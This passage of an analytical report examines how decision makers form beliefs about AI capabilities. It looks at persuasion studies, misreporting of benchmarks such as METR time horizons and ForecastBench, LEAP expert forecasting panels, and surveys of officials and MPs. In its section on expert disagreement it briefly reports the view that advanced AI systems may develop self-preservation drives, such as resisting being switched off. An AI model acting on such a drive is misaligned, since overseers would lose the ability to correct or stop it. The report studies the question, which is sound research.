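The study had no control group, but little besides the event was likely to change people's answers within about an hour. The German control group's answers also barely changed when its members were asked again, which suggests that repeating a question has little effect by itself. But some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. The second survey also came straight after the event, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

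The audience was also unusual. Its median answer before the event was 50%, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%, though they weren't told to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded. People who choose to spend an evening on this book probably react differently from a legislator who happens to have an AI briefing scheduled.

Kestin and Soares take the audience's increased confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, rising most among those who knew little beforehand. But a persuasive talk can make people more confident whether or not it is right, and an hour is a short time to become much surer about a question on which specialists disagree.

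A fairer test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally skilled speaker who thinks the risk is small. If each audience moved towards its speaker's view, both talks would have been persuasive, but at most one could have made its audience more accurate.

### What experiments with legislators have tested

No published randomised study appears to have tested whether expert advice changes what legislators or officials believe AI can do. The closest is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received expert information about AI. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only background on the think tank.

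*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislative offices that got expert information were 28% more likely than the control group to click on a link or to sign up for or attend a webinar. Offices that got a story were 34% more likely, but the difference between the two groups is too small to show that stories work better. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy were more responsive, but so were those in better-resourced legislatures. Schiff and Schiff worry that the legislatures with the least access to information may be the hardest to reach. The study measured interest, which doesn't show what anyone believed afterwards.

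Research on other subjects gives some reason to think expert advice can change policymakers' beliefs. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave US state and local policymakers well-established expert findings on three policy debates, and they moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. But in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard et al. found in experiments with 954 Danish politicians that prior attitudes distorted how they read evidence, and that more evidence made this worse. AI may be closer to Lee's case as long as the parties have no settled positions on it. However, Lee used established findings, and specialists still disagree about much of what frontier models can do.

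Only one of these studies, *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), looks directly at accuracy. It compared how well legislators and the public knew what proposed laws would cost or save. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, but expert research made them more accurate. Legislators learned and reasoned much as the public did. By the time they voted, however, they seemed to have accurate beliefs, which the study attributes to the legislative process rather than any special skill. If the same is true of AI, experiments with the public are a better guide to legislators than one might expect, and a legislator's advisers may matter more than the legislator's own knowledge.

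Legislators also have to want the evidence. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,521 local politicians, in which a training course improved statistical literacy and made them willing to pay more for evidence. Political incentives still affected how they used it.

A study of AI could follow the design of an experiment by Adam Zelizer, which he explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus in a southern US state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. Researchers could instead pick 16 tests that named AI models will take in the next few months, brief each legislator on four, and ask for the probability that the model will pass each of the 16. Once the results are in, they could measure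 the accuracy of these estimates with Brier scores. If the briefings persuade without informing, legislators' estimates will change, but they will be no more accurate on the four tests they heard about than on the other twelve.

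## How test results and forecasts change in news reports

Most decision makers learn about AI tests and forecasts from a summary by a journalist, a blogger or an aide. The writer has to leave something out, and usually keeps the number but drops the conditions under which it holds.

### From a test to a briefing note

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the best models could already do most of METR's tasks, as Planned Obsolescence explains. METR also had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

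*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news item from April, kept the 12 hours and the 50% success rate but left out the interval. Its summary added that the latest models solve eight-hour expert tasks "in under two hours", but a time horizon does not measure how long models take. The seven-month figure in the headline came from METR's original work, published in March 2025. Two months before the item appeared, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 4.3 months.

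The last two rows of this table are invented, but an aide in a hurry could easily write them.

| Version | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's result | About 12 hours at 50% success on software tasks, interval 5.3 to 66 hours | |
| News item | About 12 hours at 50% success on software tasks | The interval |
| Briefing note | AI can now complete 12-hour expert tasks. | The success rate, the type of task, and the model and its date |
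| Speech | AI can do a day and a half of an expert's work. | The difference between a benchmark and a job |

A minister who hears the speech may greatly overestimate what the model can do in an ordinary office but underestimate what it can do on long software tasks, where its true time horizon could be several times 12 hours.

Writers also attribute newer figures to older work. In November, Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review article about METR's chart, which the magazine said people often misinterpret. According to the summary, the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, but METR's original figure was seven months.

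### The dispute over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP surveys, also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark for predictions of real events. Half of its questions are about data such as share prices and interest rates, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

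Participants in LEAP's fifth wave, published on February 23, 2026, forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. It said people disagreed about how much beating the score would mean, but didn't give their reasons.

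Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes both versions of the report. In the full version, many forecasters thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data but struggled with geopolitics. Others thought the test favoured AI because the human score was fixed in 2024 and developers could enter many systems. One respondent wrote that if developers entered enough systems, one would eventually pass "by chance".

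Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to calling the superforecasters "bullish" when they expected an early AI win partly because of how the test worked. The institute was right about the dates, since 2028 was the earliest median. But someone who read only the blog post could easily conclude that superforecasters expected AI to be better than them at forecasting by 2028, and many did not expect that. They also disagreed about how easy the test was, and one expected the last stretch to be "brutally hard" for AI.

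Good Judgment also misreported Brier scores on market questions, giving 0.40 for superforecasters and 0.59 for the nearest AI system. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than either. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a later Good Judgment post, gives about 0.039 and 0.059, so Good Judgment had apparently misplaced the decimal point.

The institute does not seem to have replied directly to the complaint about "bullish", although *Introducing LEAP* records that it had reworded an earlier LEAP result after criticism. In July, it acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human scores age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

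### How AI forecasters have done since

For months, headlines claimed more progress than the results showed. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By January 2026, TokenRing's *The Death of the Gut Feeling* gave November 2026 as the expected date, under a headline about AI agents closing the gap. Lightning Rod, which enters its own system in the ranking, published *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, but reported further down in the article that superforecasters still ranked first.

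In March, four Google DeepMind models passed the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators said that AI had caught up. Good Judgment pointed out that this leaderboard leaves out market questions, and that three of the four models had slipped back by April. On the main leaderboard, superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

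That lead had gone by July. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters overall. One system, built by Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the institute wrote only that parity was "likely". In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the post and a forecasting contest to support the claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people.

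Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated the objection to the 2024 scores and added that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also raised the problem that models can copy the market's price for a question, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters. One model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found in August that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored about 70.9 by repeating the price. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, so copying the price it was shown doesn't explain the system's result.

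Dominus also found that scores from different dates can't be compared, because the scale depends on how hard the current pool of questions is. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. A briefing that compared the superforecasters' April score with Cassi's August score would put the superforecasters almost four points ahead, when Cassi was one point ahead in August.

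Contests on the forecasting website Metaculus avoid the problem of old human scores, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, which could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the professionals' lead "by a large margin", which described 2025 better than the latest season.

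In late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such contests to exhibition matches. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, was sceptical of them a year earlier but now thinks they are hard to dismiss.

The best AI systems are therefore about level with top human forecasters on fairly short-term yes-or-no questions. If the July result holds, the superforecasters' median forecast of 2028 was about two years too late, while the institute's October 2025 projection was close.

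An official who hears that "AI matches superforecasters" and asks an ordinary chatbot a question may still get a weaker forecast. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines several models. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that, in autumn 2025, good additions of this kind improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The result also may not apply to the questions officials most need answered, such as what would happen if a law passed. The institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, and Alexander reports that experts still think it is behind top superforecasters on them.

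### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

Many executives have heard that 95% of companies' AI projects fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The companies and projects were not a random sample.

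About 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool made for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded with one. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives judged that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

Out of every 100 organisations, 40 never investigated a tool, 40 investigated one but ran no pilot, 15 ran a pilot that failed and 5 ran one that succeeded. The failure rate among those that ran a pilot was therefore 75%, not 95%. General-purpose chatbots did much better. 50% of organisations piloted them and 40% succeeded, which is four out of five of those that ran a pilot.

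Fortune reported in a headline that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The NANDA researchers had encouraged this misreading by writing that 95% of organisations were getting no return. A 75% failure rate would still matter to a board planning a similar project. But the figures depend on both the models and how well organisations chose and introduced the tools, and the research dates from the first half of 2025.

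### How evidence goes stale

Even an accurate summary becomes misleading when the models improve. If time horizons double every *d* months, a briefing based on the best model of *m* months ago understates today's horizon by a factor of

2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup>

If AI time horizons double every four months, the horizon in a year-old briefing is too low by a factor of eight. METR's January estimate of 4.3 months gives a factor of about seven. That estimate may change, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data in November and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons were much less certain. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

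| Age of the evidence | Understated by, if horizons double every 4.3 months | Understated by, if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 6.9 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 48 times | 11 times |

A test result is as old as the model tested, even when the briefing that cites it is new. An aide who cites METR's study of software developers in a December 2026 briefing is describing models that are well over a year old.

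Using an old growth rate also distorts predictions. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2027, but a reader who trusted the April headline would expect it in spring 2028.

These multiples apply only to the length of software tasks. A model with seven times the horizon is not seven times as useful, and, as Fithian found, the same multiple can represent very different gains in difficulty. Some information, such as a good explanation of how a benchmark works or of what a company stands to gain from a claim, may stay accurate for years.

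Forecasts can go out of date even faster than test results. In LEAP's fourth wave, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026. By the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. That was 5 of 15 problems, according to a note under the post, so the jump looks larger in percentages than it was. A policymaker who saw only the 14% forecast would have been planning for a level that AI had already passed.

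### Whom journalists quote and how they describe AI

Companies strongly influence which AI stories people read. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed.

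Coverage can also make AI seem more like a person. Lin cites research showing that computer scientists increasingly describe their systems in human terms and that news reports amplify this. These descriptions may encourage people to project human traits onto AI. Coverage also focused more on AI's dangers after ChatGPT appeared.

Sceptical phrases can lose their context in the same way. Critics first used "stochastic parrots" as shorthand for a broad argument about the size of language models, the origin of their data and the harms of human-like text. Lin argues that people then began using it as a complete account of what the models are. Someone who believes a model only repeats text may dismiss good evidence that it can solve new problems.

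No published study appears to have tested whether news coverage changes what legislators, officials or executives believe AI can do. Lin cites national surveys that link the public's metaphors for AI to trust and adoption, but the surveys don't show where people got the metaphors. Ministers and executives may also shape the coverage with their own beliefs, since journalists quote them.

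## What forecasting panels show about experts, company leaders and the public

A minister who reads an interview with a lab leader and another with a sceptical professor learns two opinions but not how common each one is. A forecasting panel asks hundreds of people the same precise question and records how much their answers differ. LEAP does this for AI about once a month.

### How LEAP works

LEAP began in June 2025, and each wave has five or six questions. Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public.

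The policy specialists are mostly think-tank researchers, and 75 of the 119 worked at organisations such as Brookings, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. LEAP has no group for people who hold office, such as legislators and ministers, or who sit on boards. Its results therefore show what a decision maker's advisers may believe, which can differ from what the decision maker believes.

For most quantities, panelists give three numbers. Suppose an expert answers 9%, 18% and 28% when asked what share of US working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The expert sees a one-in-four chance that the true share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will be above 28%. Panelists also explain their answers, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The Forecasting Research Institute decides in advance how it will settle each question,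 and it pays prizes for accuracy using scoring rules of the same kind as the Brier score.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Only about 7% of the experts on the institute's lists of candidates took part. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited.

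Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the researchers recorded. If the people at AI companies who expect the fastest progress are too busy to answer surveys, giving more weight to their colleagues will not capture their views. Similarly, the public sample is weighted to match the US population on age, income, education and party, but most of its members had already stuck with demanding studies, so they are probably more attentive than the average voter.

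### Experts and the public

In the 2025 waves, the experts generally expected more from AI than the public did. This table gives medians, except in the last row, which gives averages.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US working hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
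| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

Both FrontierMath medians now look far too low, since GPT-6 Astra has scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of these forecasts and more on 21%. For example, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of sales in 2027 than the experts did, but a smaller share in 2040.

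Forecasts by experts and the public overlap a great deal. In a random pairing of one expert with one member of the public, the expert expects more progress about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. A lawmaker therefore can't infer much about a constituent's forecast just from knowing that the constituent isn't an expert.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of the forecasts, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26%. They thought driverless cars would provide only 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, but put the share of new drug sales in 2040 at 45%, almost double the experts' figure.

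Experts' forecasts differed little by field. Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert groups in pairs on every question and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the common idea that industry staff are more enthusiastic about AI than economists, who are seen as sceptical. But the groups were small enough that the comparisons could have missed moderate differences. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so people who build frontier models could still differ from everyone else.

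### Lab leaders

The heads of those companies have made much bolder forecasts than the panel's median expert. Murphy and colleagues collected examples, several of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.

| Lab leader | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | By 2030, AI will almost certainly be more intelligent than all humans combined. |
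| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything. |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during President Trump's second term. |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI may arrive in five to ten years, possibly nearer five. |

Murphy and colleagues summarize the lab leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. But Hassabis's range is 2030 to 2035, so the leaders also disagree with one another.

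Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% from January 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of 4% or more.

These comparisons are all inexact because the lab leaders were speaking in interviews and posts, mostly without giving probabilities or a test for whether their predictions had come true. Altman's definition of "AGI" may be less demanding than the panel's. But Amodei's is about as demanding as the one LEAP used in 2026. The median expert gave a date of 2050 for that definition, so different definitions can't explain most of the gap between Amodei's forecast and the experts'.

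Many panelists doubted that powerful AI would quickly change the world. One argued that speeding up most of an economy makes the remaining slow parts matter more, just as a blocked canal matters more when shipping grows. If AI instantly did half of a ten-month project, the project would still take five months. Others pointed to the lab leaders' track records, and one called Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code "a fantastic dud".

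LEAP can't establish why the lab leaders expect so much more. Apart from their commercial interests and access to unreleased models, one reason may be that people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to start a company to build it.

### What a median hides

A briefing that gives only the experts' median of 18% for working hours leaves out two kinds of doubt. Each expert is unsure, and the experts disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues separated the two by fitting a probability distribution to each expert's three numbers, pooling the distributions and splitting the total variance, a standard measure of spread:

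total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

Averaged over all questions of this type, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement among them for 51%.

An invented example shows why it matters whether uncertainty comes from each expert's own doubt or from disagreement between experts. In one panel, ten experts all forecast 20%, but each thinks the answer could easily be 15 points higher or lower. In another, five experts are certain of 5% and five are certain of 35%. Both panels average 20% and can have the same total variance. In the first panel, every expert is unsure, so a decision maker has to prepare for a wide range. In the second, nobody expects 20% and at least half the experts are wrong, so it would be worth asking both sides for their evidence.

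LEAP's experts are about halfway between those extremes. Their pooled forecasts for working hours in 2030 had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and the experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variance. If the experts all agreed but stayed as unsure as they are, the standard deviation would fall only to about 16 points (22 × √0.53).

The experts disagreed especially widely about drugs. Their median forecast for 2040 was 25% of new sales, but a quarter of them said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. A health minister who planned for 25% would be relying on a figure that many of the experts think is badly wrong.

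Among the public, individual uncertainty explained only 37% of the variance. Members of the public therefore disagreed with each other more, relative to their own uncertainty, than the experts did. These percentages depend partly on the shape of the distributions the researchers fitted, because three numbers are not enough to show much about a person's views on extreme outcomes.

### Updates in 2026

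In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave about how much AI will matter by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public, so the gap between experts and the public widened slightly.

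About three-quarters of those who answered twice stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than one. The average forecast rose, but a report that "experts now expect more from AI" would be wrong about many individual experts.

The same wave included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

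The institute's headline for this result gives 2050 without the condition. With the condition included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and AGI becomes more likely than not sometime in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from different experts. Good Judgment had already complained that the institute's summary of the ForecastBench question left out important qualifications.

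The panel's dates for an eight-hour time horizon (2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public) fit poorly with its forecasts for the end of 2026. Asked for the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by then, the median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. (A preview of Claude Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.)

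Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, or about nine months even at METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling. The experts' median forecasts allow at least three years for it, and the public's allow about ten years for 1.4 doublings. Either most panelists expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered the two questions without checking one answer against the other. A decision maker could ask an adviser for both forecasts and see whether the adviser can explain the progress expected between them.

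### More harm and more benefit

Two later waves covered AI's effects on people's lives. In May and June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least one event by 2050 that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A single serious transport accident could pass that threshold, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

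The wave also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and at 2% if it is slow. A legislator who quotes either figure should also state its condition. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and uses the 2% figure for all other cases should put the overall risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%).

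The next wave, in June and July, was about benefits. The median expert predicted that US life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress, compared with 79 today. The experts also expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case.

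Experts can thus be more worried than the public about a serious AI accident and more hopeful about AI overall. In the spring wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. If AI becomes very powerful, it can do more good and more harm. An expert who warns a politician about accidents doesn't necessarily want to stop the technology.

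### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first wave described three possible worlds in 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into weeks or days. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this world a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. This result, one of LEAP's most quotable, contained a mistake.

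The experts had actually been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists in 2030 would choose each description as the best match. The institute corrected the text after critics pointed this out. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

An expected share of votes is not a probability. Let *p* be the chance that progress really is rapid, *r* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" in that case, and *s* the share who would choose it otherwise. The expected share is

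*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*

If everyone would recognise rapid progress and nobody would see it where it was absent, an answer of 23% means *p* is 23%. If only half the panel would recognise it, and still nobody would see it where it was absent, *p* is 46%. If 80% would recognise it but 20% would choose "rapid" anyway, *p* is 5%. The survey did not ask for *r* or *s*, so nobody can tell which of these cases the experts had in mind.

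Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, but it includes AI that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and robots that unload dishwashers in some homes. It was also the lowest option, so its figure includes anyone who expected even less progress.

The answers still show that experts expected the panel to be divided in 2030, with about half choosing the moderate scenario and the rest split between the other two. The public's average for rapid progress was slightly higher than the experts', at 26%, although the public expected less progress on most specific questions. The results for FrontierMath, working hours and drugs came from separate questions, so the error does not affect them. The AGI question also depends on panelists' future opinions, but it asks for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, that more than half will agree.

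### What economists and others expect for the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used three similar scenarios but asked respondents directly for the probability of each. They surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy professionals, superforecasters and the US public. The policy professionals again came from American think tanks and research institutions.

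The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, which is still above typical official and private forecasts of 2% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists attributed this partly to businesses' slow adoption of earlier technologies and to an ageing population.

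Respondents then forecast the economy again under each scenario. In the rapid-progress scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year. They expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. The experts as a whole attributed about half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the US has seen similar growth and participation rates before, and some lab leaders predict far greater upheaval.

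Asking for forecasts under each scenario also helps show why experts disagree. Economists' forecasts spread out when everyone assumed rapid AI progress, whereas they would be expected to move closer together if experts differed mainly over how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they differ on what very capable AI would do to an economy.

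A finance minister whose advisers disagree about growth could use the same method by asking each of them what growth they would expect if AI could do most mental work by 2030. If their answers still differ widely, better evidence about AI capabilities won't settle the disagreement.

Economists and the public also supported different policies despite making similar forecasts. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee, while the public supported all three. Correcting a legislator's beliefs about AI may therefore change their vote less than one might expect.

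### Knowledge of safety research and views on risk

Experts disagree even more about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether this disagreement is related to what they have read. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety research, and their agreement with nine statements.

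Many accomplished researchers knew little about AI safety ideas. For instance, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the argument that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which doesn't match the paper's table.) The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

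Opinions tended to fall into two sets. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. But the two sets overlapped somewhat. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

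Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts would improve the debate. That would help if ignorance causes the lack of concern, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. The most worried respondents, though, knew slightly less than other respondents about machine learning itself. The test also measured familiarity with terminology, so a researcher who had thought hard about whether an AI system would resist being switched off, but had never seen the term "instrumental convergence", would have counted as unfamiliar with the idea.

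## What legislators, officials and executives say in surveys

LEAP's policy specialists may advise decision makers, but few of them hold office. Other researchers have surveyed legislators, officials and executives directly, mostly about their attitudes to AI, the laws they prefer and how much they use it. An official could answer such questions without having any idea whether a frontier model could finish an eight-hour software task.

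### Local officials in the United States

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local officials for researchers, drew an independent random sample for each wave from places with more than 1,000 residents. The results can therefore show how officials' views changed as a group, but not whether any individual's views did.

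Across both waves, 54% of officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position. (The paper's summary gives 52%.) 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, while 34% thought it likely. Officials answered the question about future decisions by choosing 0%, 10%, 25%, 75%, 90%, 100% or "don't know". There was no option between 25% and 75% for those who thought the chance was about even, so some of the 57% may have been close to undecided.

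That was the only main question that required a probability, and it was about the officials' own agenda. How informed people feel may not match how accurate their beliefs about AI are. For example, someone who feels well informed may be relying on a demonstration they saw two years ago.

The officials also gave their views on AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. For example, 83% expected more surveillance, 62% expected more innovation, and 48% expected fewer local jobs, while 17% expected more jobs. These answers depend partly on what the officials thought AI would be able to do, but they don't show how capable the officials expected it to be, because fairly simple face recognition is enough for someone to expect more surveillance.

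Respondents became much more pessimistic about AI between the waves. In 2022, 37% expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% negative. A year later, the figures were 22% and 55%, and support for government regulation had risen from 56% to 74%. Officials may have come to see AI as more capable because of ChatGPT, or they may have become more worried about how people would use it without changing their view of its abilities.

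### MPs, peers and Congress

In May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 of the 650 British MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society, so at least a fifth were optimistic without feeling that they understood those effects. With a sample this small, the 23% could easily be 7 points too high or too low, and the 2024 election has since replaced about half of all MPs.

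YouGov also asked MPs how comfortable they were with particular uses of AI. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 57% were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam or fraud, while 46% were uncomfortable with it deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. An MP in that 46% might think the systems make too many mistakes, or might think they work very well and still want a person to decide.

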